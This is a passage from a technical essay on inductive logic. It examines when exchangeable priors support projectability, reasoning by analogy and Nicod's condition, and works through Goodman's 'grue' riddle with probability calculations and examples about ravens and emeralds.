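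| Number the guards will execute | Variance | Captive's risk at first | Her risk once the guards choose someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 8 or 12 | 4 | 0.100 | 0.095 |
| 7 or 13 | 9 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 or 15 | 25 | 0.100 | 0.116 |

So a captive can reasonably become more afraid when the guards choose someone else, if she is unsure enough about how many they intend to kill.

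Carnap's formula also covers the camp if λ can be negative. Huttegger notes that the constants in the general formula must be either all positive or all negative, and that they must be positive if the exchangeable sequence is infinite. With λ = −100 and an initial risk of 0.1, the risk after the first execution is (1 − 10)/(1 − 100) = 9/99, which is correct.

The failure is usually small. With an exchangeable prior and no background knowledge, the probability of ψb can fall by at most (1 − p)/(N − 1). For the camp, this bound is 0.9/99, or about 0.009, and for a million birds it is negligible. The drop becomes serious only when few unexamined objects remain. If two captives are left and the guards still have one to choose, choosing one makes the other safe.

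The emerald prior that favours mixed pairs is an extreme case of this kind. It gives the same probabilities as drawing two stones from a bag of two green and two blue, where the probability that both are green is 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/6. The prior can therefore describe two emeralds from a collection of four, but not from a collection of five in which every pair has the same probabilities, because the number of green stones would then need a negative variance, which is impossible.

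This suggests a modest extra condition for a finite world, which is that the exchangeable prior be extendable. A prior is extendable if the N objects could be the first N of an infinite exchangeable sequence. Someone who thinks of the ravens on an island as a sample of the ravens there might have been will have such a prior. An extendable prior satisfies weak projectability for any background knowledge about other objects, however few objects are left.

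Whether she ought to have an exchangeable prior is a separate matter. Huttegger contrasts two answers. The early Carnap thought rationality requires exchangeability of anyone with no evidence about the order of outcomes. De Finetti regarded it as a personal judgement that presupposes knowledge of the particular situation. Neth gives a case that favours de Finetti. Suppose that emeralds appear in the order green, blue, green, blue, and so on for a long time. At some point it seems reasonable to expect the pattern to continue, but under an exchangeable prior the probability that the next stone is green depends only on how many were green so far, so it stays near 1/2. A reasoner who notices the pattern will expect a blue stone after each green one, and so has good reason to violate projectability. The proof therefore supports the rule only where the order or position of the objects carries no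 information, as with birds met at random.

### Why analogy does not follow

With two properties, the chance θ is replaced by four chances, one for each complete description, which add up to 1. Kließ and Paris (2018), in *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, state this form of de Finetti's theorem for any number of properties. A calculation with just two possible sets of chances shows that reasoning by analogy, unlike projectability, does not follow from the theorem's symmetry assumption.

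A birdwatcher visits an island. She thinks ravens are equally likely to be scarce or common there. If they are scarce, each bird she meets has a 0.1 chance of being a black raven and a 0.1 chance of being a raven of another colour. If they are common, these chances are 0.3 and 0.6. So half of the ravens are black if ravens are scarce, but only a third if they are common. Her prior is exchangeable and extendable, and she has no background knowledge. Bird b is a raven.

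| What she knows | Probability that ravens are common | Probability that b is black |
|---|---|---|
| b is a raven | 0.818 | 0.364 |
| a and b are ravens | 0.953 | 0.341 |
| a and b are ravens, and a is black | 0.931 | 0.345 |

Given that b is a raven, the probability that b is black starts at 0.2/0.55 ≈ 0.364, the average chance of a black raven divided by the average chance of a raven. When she learns that a is also a raven, she becomes more confident that ravens are common, and so that most are not black, and the probability falls to 0.145/0.425 ≈ 0.341. When she learns that a is black, it rises slightly to 0.05/0.145 ≈ 0.345. Overall, learning of one black raven has made it less likely that another raven is black, which is the opposite of what reasoning by analogy requires.

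The two pieces of news about a behave differently in general. Let p be the chance that a bird is a raven and x the chance that it is a black raven. The probability that b is black is then

- E[x]/E[p], if b is a raven and she knows nothing about a;
- E[px]/E[p²], if a is a raven as well;
- E[x²]/E[px], if a is also black.

E[px]² is at most E[p²] × E[x²] by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products. Dividing both sides by E[p²] × E[px] gives E[px]/E[p²] ≤ E[x²]/E[px]. So once the reasoner knows that both birds are ravens, learning that a is black never lowers the probability that b is black. It leaves the probability unchanged only if she is already certain what share of ravens is black. Background knowledge about other birds changes only the weights in the averages, so the inequality still holds.

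The same proof works for any description that a and b share, which makes projectability somewhat more secure. If she knows that both are ravens, or that neither is, learning that one has a certain colour can never make it less likely that the other has it.

No such inequality holds between E[x]/E[p] and E[px]/E[p²]. Whether a second raven makes b more or less likely to be black depends on how the reasoner thinks the number of ravens is related to their colour. If she treats how common ravens are as independent of what share of them is black, the second raven makes no difference and analogy holds, at least in its weak form. Carnap's formula treats the two as independent, so in the two-object example it supported the analogy equally whether or not the reasoner already knew that a was a raven.

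The drop on the island was small, but other beliefs can produce a large one. Suppose the birdwatcher is 99% sure that one bird in a hundred is a raven and that all ravens are black, and gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that nine birds in ten are ravens and only one raven in nine is black. Given that b is a raven, the probability that it is black is 0.577. If a is also a raven, this falls to 0.122, and if a is a black raven, it is still only 0.199. Because she expected few ravens, meeting two shifts her belief strongly towards the second possibility, and a's being black only partly reverses that shift.

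Her reasoning seems sound. The fault lies in Afshar and Sunehag's formulation, which treats the fact that a is a black raven as one piece of evidence when it contains two. People who find the inference from one black raven to another compelling are probably taking it as given that a is a raven and asking only what we can learn from its colour. Exchangeability supports that version of the inference. Afshar and Sunehag's proviso, taken literally, excludes it, so their rule as written covers only cases where the proof is unavailable.

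Someone with Carnap's prior can come to reason in almost the same way as someone with the island prior, so a defender can't dismiss the example just by calling the island prior peculiar. Under the formula (n_i + 1)/(n + 4), every possible set of totals for a survey is equally probable in advance. Suppose that she reads a survey of 1,000 other birds on a smudged page. It lists either 100 black ravens, 100 other ravens, 700 black birds that are not ravens and 100 remaining birds, or else 300, 600, 50 and 50 in the same order. The probability that raven b is black is then 0.364. It falls to 0.342 if a is also a raven, and to 0.346 if a is a black raven. Analogy therefore fails with this background knowledge, although projectability holds. Afshar and Sunehag's restriction to separate-object background excludes the smudged survey, because knowing that one of two sets of totals is correct links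 the surveyed birds to one another.

### When the reasoner knows different things about a and b

Separate-object background may describe a and b differently. With Carnap's prior, weak projectability still holds under such background in a world of two objects, but it fails when a third object is added.

This example uses the formula (n_i + 1)/(n + 4) again. Bird a is a raven, bird b is not, and neither's colour is known. Bird c is black, but the birdwatcher could not tell what kind of bird it was. All of this is separate-object background. The probability that b is black is 7/12, or 0.583. When she learns that a is black, the probability falls to 4/7, or 0.571.

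The cause is a change of mind about c.

| | c is a raven | c is not a raven |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before she learns a's colour | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability after she learns that a is black | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Probability that b is black in that case | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If c is not a raven, it is a black bird of b's sort and makes b more likely to be black. If c is a raven, then under Carnap's formula its colour does not change the probability that b is black. Learning that a is black gives her a reason to think that ravens are often black, and hence that c, the dark shape, was a raven. This makes c weaker evidence that b is black, so the probability that b is black falls from 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12 to 4/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 2/3 = 4/7.

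This seems a sensible response. A detective who has attributed a footprint to the gardener has less reason to suspect the cook because of it, and the birdwatcher reasons the same way about the dark shape. The result does not depend on λ = 4. If the four complete descriptions are equally probable at the start, the probability falls by 1/(2 × (λ + 2) × (λ + 3)). This is positive for every λ > 0, so every learning function in this family violates weak projectability for some separate-object background. With λ = 1 the probability falls from 0.667 to 0.625, and as λ approaches zero the fall approaches 1/12.

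The effect is never large, and it depends on the assumption that a raven's colour has no direct bearing on the colour of other birds. A prior on which any black bird makes every other bird slightly more likely to be black could offset the effect, but it would have to do so for every possible combination of partly described objects, which exchangeability does not ensure.

If the reasoner expects a contrast between the two kinds, projectability can fail badly without a third object. Suppose she is studying an unfamiliar species in which half the birds are male. She thinks that either 80% of males and 20% of females are bright, or the reverse, and considers the two equally likely. Bird a is male and bird b is female. The probability that b is bright is 0.5, but learning that a is bright lowers it to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. This happens even though her prior is exchangeable and extendable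 and her background knowledge describes each bird separately. Her expectation of a contrast is also reasonable, since many duck species show one.

De Finetti had considered situations of this type, including, as Huttegger describes, medical trials on men and women. Someone may regard the patients as exchangeable within each sex but not across the sexes. Results for men then affect that person's predictions for women only through a prior opinion about how the two success rates are related. De Finetti saw this as a form of analogical inference and expected results for one group to have some influence on predictions for the other, though the mathematics does not require that influence to be positive.

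Both examples bear on Afshar and Sunehag's statement that they found no case of separate-object background in which projectability conflicts with intuition. The bright male is such a case if it is reasonable to start with the belief that the sexes differ. They could answer that this belief is a link between objects, hidden in the prior. That answer is less convincing for the dark shape, because Carnap's prior contains no special belief about contrasts or fixed totals. The fall there comes from ordinary learning about ravens, combined with ignorance about one bird. The proof from exchangeability supports a safer version of the rule, which would apply only when the reasoner knows the same things about a and b.

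### Stronger principles in pure inductive logic

Mathematicians have examined whether stronger rules of the same kind could hold. Pure inductive logic, as Paris and Vencovská describe it, studies an agent who assigns probabilities to sentences whose predicates have no meaning for it, and works out which priors satisfy principles that look rational. They argue that if we cannot settle what is rational in this simplest case, we should not expect to do better in the wider cases that interest philosophers. Exchangeability implies instantial relevance, but some priors that are not exchangeable also satisfy it.

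Under a generalised principle of instantial relevance, evidence that is more specific than a prediction ought not to lower the prediction's probability. For example, finding a black raven ought not to lower the probability that the next object is black, since every black raven is black. Paris and Vencovská report that some exchangeable priors violate this principle when there are at least two predicates. On the island, suppose that 70% of all birds are black birds other than ravens if ravens are scarce, and that no bird other than a raven is black if ravens are common. The probability that b is black is initially 0.55. It rises to 0.664 if the birdwatcher learns only that a is black, as projectability requires. But it falls to 0.425 if she learns that a is a black raven, because a raven is evidence that ravens are common and that black birds are therefore fewer. In 2006 Christopher Nix and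 Jeff Paris took the generalised principle as a requirement and derived from it a continuum of priors separate from Carnap's.

The results for analogy are more discouraging. Following an idea of Carnap's, logicians have looked for priors on which observing an object supports predictions of similar objects more than predictions of dissimilar ones. One way to measure the distance between two complete descriptions is to count the predicates on which they differ. A non-black raven is at distance 1 from a black raven, and a non-black non-raven is at distance 2. The strict analogy principle requires that observing an object at a smaller distance always give more support, whatever the reasoner knows about other objects. Carnap's formula with λ = 4 violates this principle because it gives the next object probability 1/5 of being a black raven whether the first was a non-black raven or a non-black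 non-raven.

Paris and Vencovská summarise which exchangeable priors satisfy the strict principle if they must also treat all predicates alike, and treat each predicate and its negation alike. With one predicate, nearly all do. With two, only a handful do, and these have no other obvious attraction. With three or more, none do. *An Analogy Principle in Inductive Logic* (2013), by Alexandra Hill and Paris, gives the proofs.

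Hill's thesis shows that, in the two-predicate case, each surviving prior is a mixture of sets of chances in which the chance of a black raven times the chance of a non-black non-raven equals the chance of a non-black raven times the chance of a black non-raven. This equation holds exactly when the two properties are independent. The problem is that someone with such a prior is certain from the outset that being a raven is unrelated to being black, and no evidence can change her mind.

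Hill illustrates this defect with a reasoner who estimates the frequency of swans and the frequency of black things separately, using the rule (n_i + 1)/(n + 2) for each. After five black swans and five white cats, she gives the next animal a probability of 6/12 × 6/12 = 1/4 of being a black swan. She gives the same probability after five white swans and five black cats. The formula (n_i + 1)/(n + 4), applied to complete descriptions, gives 6/14 in the first case and 1/14 in the second. The principle was meant to capture analogy, but it thus excludes every prior that would let her learn that swans tend to be black and cats white.

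Part of the trouble comes from the phrase "whatever the reasoner knows about other objects". Hill's proof uses background knowledge of the form "either this long report is true or that one is", which leaves two sets of chances still possible. The smudged survey had the same effect. Carnap and most later writers had considered only background knowledge that consists of complete descriptions. Under that restriction a few priors for two predicates are known to work, but Paris and Vencovská know of none for three or more and are tempted to conjecture that none exists. They suggest a more lenient comparison, in which one object counts as closer than another only if it shares all the features that the other shares and at least one more. Some priors satisfy this version for any number of predicates, but the example they give again treats the predicates separately.

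Some logicians have instead given up exchangeability and built similarity into the formula for the next observation. Spohn, in *Analogy and Inductive Logic*, objected that Ilkka Niiniluoto's systems of this type lose both symmetry and positive instantial relevance.

These negative results do not refute Afshar and Sunehag's rule, because it does not require a black raven to give more support than a less similar object would. Carnap's prior can satisfy their rule for two objects while violating the strict analogy principle.

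A different conception of analogy has had more success. Hill and Paris (2013), in *The Counterpart Principle of Analogical Support by Structural Similarity*, consider statements that have the same form but concern different things, as when a physicist who has found a wave theory of sound takes a wave theory of light more seriously. By this principle, "all ravens are black" should lend some support to "all swans are white", or at least not count against it. Hill's thesis connects the principle with the requirement that a prior remain consistent when the language gains new predicates, and finds that many priors satisfy it. But the principle concerns support between whole statements of the same form, so it gives no reason to expect that two ravens will share a colour.

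## Proofs about predicates: why the rules cannot hold for "grue"

The proofs from symmetry work for any property ψ, including one built from simpler properties, such as "either a black raven or neither black nor a raven". Goodman's riddle makes this generality a problem. In a passage quoted in Elliott Sober's *No Model, No Inference*, Goodman observed that finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do. But finding that one man in a room is a third son does not make it more credible that the other men there are third sons. It seems that only some predicates can be projected from one case to the next, and "grue" makes it hard to say which.

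By Goodman's definition, a thing is grue if it is examined before a certain time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Suppose t is still in the future and all the emeralds examined so far are green. Then they are all grue as well. If we project "green", we expect the emeralds not examined before t to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect them to be blue. Both predictions are based on the same examined emeralds.

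Whether the definition of "grue" or of "green" mentions a time depends on which words a speaker starts with. Speakers who start with "green" and "blue" have to mention t to define "grue". Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would then have to mention t to define "green", since a green thing is one that is grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise.

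### The proof for projectability

The proof uses a simpler variant of "grue". Let F be "examined", G be "green", and X be "green if examined, and not green if unexamined". The background knowledge D is that stone a is examined and stone b is not. This is separate-object background, and it doesn't specify the colour of either stone.

1. Since a is examined, "a is X" amounts to "a is green".
2. Since b is unexamined, "b is X" amounts to "b is not green".
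3. Weak projectability for green requires pr(Gb | Ga.D) ≥ pr(Gb | D).
4. Weak projectability for X requires pr(Xb | Xa.D) ≥ pr(Xb | D). By steps 1 and 2, this means that learning that a is green must not lower the probability that b is not green.
5. So learning that a is green must not raise the probability that b is green: pr(Gb | Ga.D) ≤ pr(Gb | D).
6. By steps 3 and 5, the two probabilities are equal.

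If the weak rule holds for both predicates, a's colour is irrelevant to b's. The strong rule would require learning that a is green to both raise and lower the probability that b is green, so no prior can satisfy it for both predicates. For example, if learning that a is green raises the probability that b is green from 0.5 to 0.7, it lowers the probability that b is X from 0.5 to 0.3.

More evidence does not help, because once the reasoner knows that a is green, that fact joins the background and the same argument applies to the next examined stone. After a thousand green emeralds, the probability that an unexamined one is green is still what it was at the start. So someone who applies weak projectability to every predicate can learn nothing about unexamined emeralds from examined ones, although the rule was supposed to describe learning from experience. The argument does not depend on what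 "examined" means. If F is "raven", the colour of a known raven becomes irrelevant to the colour of any bird known not to be a raven.

This calculation only applies Goodman's point to a particular rule, but it shows that limiting background knowledge is not enough to make projectability hold. The earlier counterexamples relied on facts linking one object to another. Here the reasoner knows only that one stone is examined and another is not. Afshar and Sunehag allow ψ to be any combination of F and G, which includes X. They also describe projectability as relative to a predicate, so a reader could defend the rule by applying it to "green" and not to X, but would need a reason for the choice.

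Carnap's formula does not distinguish "green" from X, because it starts by treating the four complete descriptions alike and each predicate covers two of them. If F is "examined" instead of "raven" in the two-object example, learning that a is green raises the probability that b is green from 0.5 to 0.6, and learning that a is X raises the probability that b is X by the same amount. If the reasoner already knows that a is examined and b is not, both probabilities stay at 0.5.

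With Goodman's original "grue", which requires unexamined things to be blue, the conflict is less strict, because a stone can be some colour other than green or blue. As Sober notes, past observations can then support both the prediction that the next stone is green and the prediction that it is blue. Suppose that a box of gems comes, with equal probability, either from a mine where half the stones are green and half blue, or from one where all are red. Finding one green stone raises the probability that the next is green from 0.25 to 0.5, and raises the probability that it is blue by the same amount. So "green" and "grue" can both be projectable here, although "green" and X still cannot both be.

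The proof does not apply to the safer version of projectability, which is limited to cases in which the reasoner knows the same things about a and b. If both stones are examined, being X is the same as being green. If neither is, being X is the same as not being green, and a predicate is projectable exactly when its negation is. However, the reasoner has examined any stone she learns from and has not yet examined the stone whose colour she is predicting. If "examined" is one of her predicates, she never knows the same things about both, so the safer rule never applies to a prediction she has to make.

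### The proof for analogy

Analogy requires a third predicate, because a and b must share one property, differ in another, and leave a third to predict. Let K be "is an emerald", and keep the background that a is examined and b is not. Reasoning by analogy for green requires

pr(Gb | Kb.KGa.D) > pr(Gb | Kb.D).

For X, the rule requires the same inequality with X in place of G. Since a is examined, "a is an emerald and X" is the same evidence as "a is an emerald and green". Since b is unexamined, the inequality for X means that this evidence raises the probability that b is not green. This contradicts the inequality for G, so no prior satisfies both. If we weaken the rule to require only that the evidence not lower the probability, both versions can hold, but only if the colour of an examined emerald is irrelevant to that of an unexamined one.

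Afshar and Sunehag avoid this contradiction because they state the rule only for F and G, in a language with no other basic predicates. The contradiction appears once the language can describe a known difference between two things of the same kind, as most real analogies require.

### Projectable outright, and projectable across a difference

Maher distinguishes two senses of "projectable" that the riddle tends to blur. In *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation* he calls a predicate absolutely projectable if it satisfies the strong rule with no background knowledge. He calls ψ projectable across F if

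pr(ψb | Fa.ψa.not-Fb) > pr(ψb | not-Fb).

Here the reasoner knows that b lacks F and learns that a has both F and ψ. Maher calls his version of "grue" X. He proves that, on his probability functions, "green" and X are both absolutely projectable, but only "green" is projectable across "examined".

The table shows how large these effects are for one of his functions. In this function, "examined" and "green" each start with probability 1/2, λ is 2, and there is an even chance that the two properties are statistically independent, which means roughly that green things are as common among examined objects as among unexamined ones.

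| What the reasoner knows | Probability that b is green | Probability that b is X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a has the same property | 0.667 | 0.611 |
| b is unexamined | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b is unexamined; a is examined and has the same property | 0.583 | 0.417 |

X is projectable in the second row because the reasoner doesn't know whether anyone has examined either object. If she learns that a is X, she knows that a is either examined and green or unexamined and not green. In either case, b becomes more likely to be like a. Philosophers often say that if "green" and "grue" were both projectable, the same evidence would confirm that an object is green and also that it is not. Maher answers that no evidence can raise the probability of both a statement and its negation. He suggests that these philosophers tacitly assume we know which objects are examined.

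In Maher's proof, X is not projectable across "examined" because "green" is. If learning that a is examined and green raises the probability that an unexamined b is green, it must lower the probability that b is not green, which is the probability that b is X. This holds for every prior. The other half of the theorem, that "green" *is* projectable across "examined", depends on his probability functions. On these functions, if being green and being examined are related, the colour of an examined stone leaves the probability that an unexamined one is green at 0.5. If they are independent, a green examined stone raises it to 0.667. The 0.583 in the table is the average of the two, so the whole rise comes from the chance that green is independent of examination. Maher's functions give no such chance to the hypothesis that X is independent of examination.

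So the preference for "green" is already in the choice of basic predicates, as Maher acknowledges. If G stood for "grue", the same theorem would make "grue" rather than "green" projectable across "examined". He concludes that his functions give good results when the basic predicates express ordinary concepts, and may not when they express gerrymandered ones.

### Counting green emeralds and counting grue ones

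Neth reaches the same difficulty by asking what it means to be ignorant of how many emeralds have a property. In his example, the first emerald is grue if it is green, and any later emerald is grue if it is blue. An emerald that is not grue is bleen.

Someone who knows nothing about how many of two emeralds are green might give equal probability to none, one and two. This is the prior on which a green first emerald raises the probability that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3. But she also knows nothing about how many are grue. If she instead gives equal probability to none, one and two grue emeralds, then green-blue and blue-green have probability 1/3 each, since both stones are grue in the first sequence and bleen in the second. This is the prior that favours mixed pairs. On this prior, a green first emerald lowers the probability that the second is green to 1/3, while a grue first emerald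 raises the probability that the second is grue to 2/3.

Both priors are exchangeable for two emeralds, but with three they come apart.

| Sequence | All totals of green equally probable | All totals of grue equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| GGG | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| GGB | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| GBG | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| BGG | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| GBB | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| BGB | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| BBG | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| BBB | 1/4 | 1/12 |

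GBB and BBG each contain one green emerald, so an exchangeable prior must give them the same probability. The grue prior gives them 1/4 and 1/12. But whether exchangeability favors counting green emeralds over grue ones depends on how we describe the sequences. Neth points out that we could have recorded each sequence in terms of grue and bleen. If we then required sequences with the same number of grue emeralds to be equally probable, the requirement would rule out the green prior instead of the grue one.

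Requiring exchangeability in both vocabularies fails as a compromise because it prevents learning. With three emeralds, it makes the colour of the second independent of the colour of the first, so the probability that the second is green is still 1/2 after a green first emerald. Weak projectability causes the same loss of learning when it has to hold for both "green" and X.

Exchangeability can distinguish the priors here only because whether an emerald is examined first depends on its place in the sequence. In Afshar and Sunehag's framework, "examined" would instead be one of an object's properties. Swapping the names of two objects would then swap both their colours and whether they are examined, so exchangeability would not favour "green" over X. Carnap's formula, which gives an exchangeable prior, also treated the two alike.

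### Can both laws be projectible?

Goodman was also concerned with the laws "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Sober argues that the observed emeralds confirm both. If we sample only emeralds, each law entails that the stones examined so far are green, so finding them green raises the probability of each, as verifying a consequence normally does. This reasoning does not extend to predictions about the next stone, because neither "the next emerald is green" nor "the next emerald is grue" entails anything about earlier ones.

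For example, suppose there are ten emeralds, each either green or blue, and the first five have been examined. Suppose also that every possible number of green emeralds, from zero to ten, is equally probable.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After five green emeralds |
|---|---|---|
| All ten are green | 0.0909 | 0.5455 |
| All ten are grue | 0.0004 | 0.0022 |
| The sixth is green | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| The sixth is grue | 0.5 | 0.143 |

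Both laws become six times as probable, so "all green" is 252 times as probable as "all grue" before and after the observations. Sober concludes that evidence that both laws entail cannot change which is more probable, and that any preference for "all green" must come from the prior.

Nicod's condition can therefore hold for both "green" and "grue" in this case, because one stone can raise the probability of both laws. The sixth emerald, however, must be exactly one of the two, so projectability cannot hold for both predicates. Anyone who thinks the single-case rules are sounder than Nicod's condition has to admit that they fail more easily here. But Nicod's condition holds for "grue" only if the stone supports the law that all emeralds are grue, which almost no one takes seriously.

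In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman looked for a sense of "projectible" in which the green and grue laws cannot logically both be projectible. This follows if we require that instances make the next case highly probable. *Bayes Slays Goodman's Grue*, a forum post, points out that if the same evidence made it 99% probable that the next emerald after t is green and 99% probable that it is grue, two incompatible statements would have a total probability of 198%. This proves that no one can treat the two predicates alike and learn from both, but it doesn't show which one to favour.

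Marc Lange replied in *Earman on the Projectibility of Grue* (1994) that Earman had overlooked another important sense in which the laws cannot both be projectible, one that connects projectibility with lawlikeness, as Goodman intended. A lawlike generalisation could be a law of nature and would not be true merely by accident. Lange left open whether this connection solves the riddle, because that depends on what lawlikeness is.

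Sober denies that confirmation depends on lawlikeness. If an urn is filled with balls drawn at random from a source that is half red and half green, they could all be green only by accident. Yet each green ball we take out makes it more probable that they all are. A defender of Goodman has a good answer, because in the copper passage Goodman says that an instance confirms a law by making *other* instances more credible. If we don't put the balls back, drawing a green one doesn't change the probability that any of the others is green, so by that standard it does not confirm the accidental generalisation. Lawlikeness in Goodman's sense is therefore close to projectability, and it cannot explain why "green" is projectable unless we can recognise laws independently.

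### Ways of choosing the predicates

The simplest solution, banning every predicate built like "grue", would exclude some sound inferences. In the unfamiliar bird species whose sexes contrast, one can define a predicate "bright if male, dull if female". Learning that a male has this property, because he is bright, raises the probability that a female has it from 0.5 to 0.68. For these birds, one should not project "bright" itself from one sex to the other.

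Goodman's criterion was entrenchment. A predicate becomes entrenched as people use it in predictions and generalisations, and when two hypotheses conflict we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. "Green" has a long record of such use and "grue" has almost none. Sober finds it mysterious that people's use of a word should be evidence about emeralds. Entrenchment is a fact about the past, and the riddle is that the past fits both predictions. The usual success of predictions about green things does not solve the riddle, because before t anyone who had predicted that the next emerald would be grue would have succeeded just as often. Some philosophers reply that Goodman wanted to describe our inductive practice, not justify it, but Sober also doubts that the description is accurate.

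W. V. Quine proposed in "Natural Kinds" (1969) that the projectible predicates are those true of all and only the things of some kind. Green emeralds resemble one another more than grue ones do, and he thought that natural selection had given us a sense of similarity that partly matches the kinds in nature. This is a plausible account of why people project "green", but there is a formal problem with using it to restrict which predicates are projectible. Quine held that the negation of a projectible predicate is usually not projectible, because things that are not green, for example, do not form a kind. But if learning that a is green raises the probability that b is green, then learning that a is not green must raise the probability that b is not green. Projectability, defined as this inequality, therefore cannot hold for "green" and fail for "not green".

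Belonging to the same kind can still be a reason to expect things to share a colour. Sober suggests that we expect emeralds to be alike because we think they share a microstructure that determines their colour. He adds that this belief already covers emeralds no one has examined, so it is an empirical assumption that goes beyond past observations. He regards such assumptions as unavoidable, and rejects the idea that "all green" deserves a higher probability just because it is simpler.

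Carnap tried to exclude "grue" with a rule for setting up the language. *Explication of Inductive Probability* (Maher 2010) explains that Carnap's basic properties had to belong to a single "modality", such as colour, shape or age. "Grue" combines colour with time, so it cannot be a basic property. Critics object that "grue" and its alternatives could also be called a modality. Maher replies that Carnap did not mean this and that Carnap's examples are clear enough for "readers of good will", though Carnap himself admitted that the concept needed clarification. The rule may be good advice for choosing a language, but it gives someone who already uses "grue" no reason to stop.

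*Random Emeralds* (Neth 2025) looks instead at how we came to observe the stones. In the best case for induction, we sample at random, and whether an emerald is green is probabilistically independent of when we observe it. According to the abstract of a conference talk with the same title, these two conditions imply that the prior should be exchangeable with respect to green and blue. That explains the factor of 252 in the example of ten emeralds. There are 252 ways to arrange five green and five blue stones, and "all grue" is one of them. An exchangeable prior gives every arrangement the same probability, so the prior probability of "all grue" cannot exceed 1/252. The limit is much weaker when few stones remain unexamined. If 99 of 100 emeralds have been examined, it is 1/100.

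This is the most useful of the proposals because it replaces a judgement about words with one about the world, which we can sometimes check. Random sampling alone would not be enough. If half of all emeralds were green, being green and being grue could both be independent of when we observe the emeralds, but at any other proportion only one of them can be. We therefore need a reason to think that being green is the independent one, and the usual reason is that looking at a stone does not change its colour. *Counterfactuals and Grue* describes a popular answer to the riddle along these lines: if we had not observed a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. Most of us would accept this because of what we already believe about stones and light.

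A subjectivist does not expect any further reason. On the view that Neth attributes to Brian Skyrms, exchangeability for green and exchangeability for grue express different judgements about how to reason inductively, and nothing objective decides between them. Skyrms does not conclude that any such judgement is acceptable. In his essay "Bayesian Projectibility" he endorses the broad outline of Goodman's approach, in which present judgements of projectibility rest on past ones and the results of past projections. He accepts that this is circular but doesn't think it is viciously so. The approach explains how a reasoner can revise her judgements, but someone who started with "grue" could revise hers in the same way and, before t, would have had no failed projections.

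Groves separates two complaints that philosophers have made against Carnap over "grue". The first is that inductive logic cannot express the assumption that only some predicates are projectable, but it can, as Maher's functions illustrate. The second is that inductive logic cannot justify that assumption. Groves accepts this but thinks it unfair to demand a justification, because no one else has given one either. Afshar and Sunehag could give the same answer if they limited projectability and analogy to chosen predicates. But they would then be relying on a judgement about emeralds or ravens that does not come from the rules, and someone who preferred "grue" could adopt both rules and still predict blue emeralds.

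## Proofs about Nicod's condition: where it conflicts with projectability

Projectability also conflicts with Nicod's condition. Unlike Goodman's riddle, which depends on predicates that nobody uses, this conflict needs only the ordinary predicates "raven" and "black". The smallest proof uses two objects and one observation.

### The two-object proof

Suppose a reasoner knows that object 1 is not black and that object 2 is black, but does not know what kind of thing either is. This knowledge is separate-object background. Object 2 cannot be a non-black raven, so H, the law that all ravens are black, is true exactly when object 1 is not a raven. The reasoner then learns that object 2 is a raven.

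1. Object 2 is a black raven, so Nicod's condition requires the probability of H to rise.
2. Given what she knows, H amounts to "object 1 is not a raven". Nicod's condition therefore requires the probability that object 1 is a raven to fall.
3. Weak projectability for "raven" forbids that fall, because she has just found another raven.

No prior can satisfy both rules with this background. The proof is the simplest case of a theorem by Afshar and Sunehag, and it does not assume exchangeability or any particular formula. Under Carnap's formula with λ = 4, the probability of H is 0.5 before and after the observation. This satisfies weak projectability but violates Nicod's condition. Maher's function from the example of green and unexamined objects also applies here if "black" replaces "examined" and "raven" replaces "green". Finding that object 2 is a raven then raises the probability that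 object 1 is a raven from 0.5 to 0.583, so the probability that all ravens are black falls from 0.5 to 0.417.

Reasoning by analogy does not apply to this case. It allows a conclusion about object 1 to be drawn from object 2 only if the reasoner knows of a property they share, and she knows only that they differ in colour. Someone who accepts analogy can therefore accept either of the other rules.

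The proof uses projectability where its support is weakest, so it is not obvious that Nicod's condition is the rule to give up. The reasoner knows different things about the two objects, and exchangeability guarantees projectability only when she knows the same things about both. Nicod's condition is also a kind of projection here. It is the strong form of projectability for the predicate "raven if black, and not a raven if not black". Object 2 satisfies this predicate by being a raven, and object 1 satisfies it if it is not a raven. The predicate has the same structure as X, "green if examined, and not green if unexamined". Choosing between the rules therefore means choosing whether to project an ordinary predicate or a grue-like one.

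The ordinary predicate is usually, but not always, the better choice. Suppose the unfamiliar bird species whose sexes contrast has one male and one female, and consider the law "all males are bright". Learning that the female is dull raises the probability that the male is bright, and so the probability of the law, from 0.5 to 0.68. The female is neither bright nor male, so Nicod's condition requires this increase for the law in the form "whatever is not bright is not male". Projectability for "bright" wrongly implies that the probability falls.

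### Objects the reasoner has already half described

A defender of Nicod's condition could object that the two-object proof isn't about a newly discovered black raven. The reasoner already knew that object 2 was black, and therefore no exception to the law, so she learned only that it was a raven.

Hempel relied on a similar distinction. He accepted that an object that is neither black nor a raven confirms the law, but thought that if we already know an object is not a raven, its colour is no evidence about ravens. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, point out that Hempel's own formal theory of confirmation does not allow both claims, because on that theory whatever confirms a hypothesis without background information also confirms it with any background information. Probability theory allows the distinction, because learning that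 an object is not black when we already know it is not a raven can change the law's probability differently from learning both facts together.

So a defender could limit Nicod's condition to objects about which the reasoner knows nothing. In the two-object world this removes the conflict, because Carnap's prior with λ = 4 satisfies both the limited condition and weak projectability, for ravens and for blackness, with any separate-object background. For example, if the reasoner knows only that object 1 is not black, the probability of H is 0.4. Learning that object 2 is a black raven raises it to 0.5, because object 2 might have been an exception.

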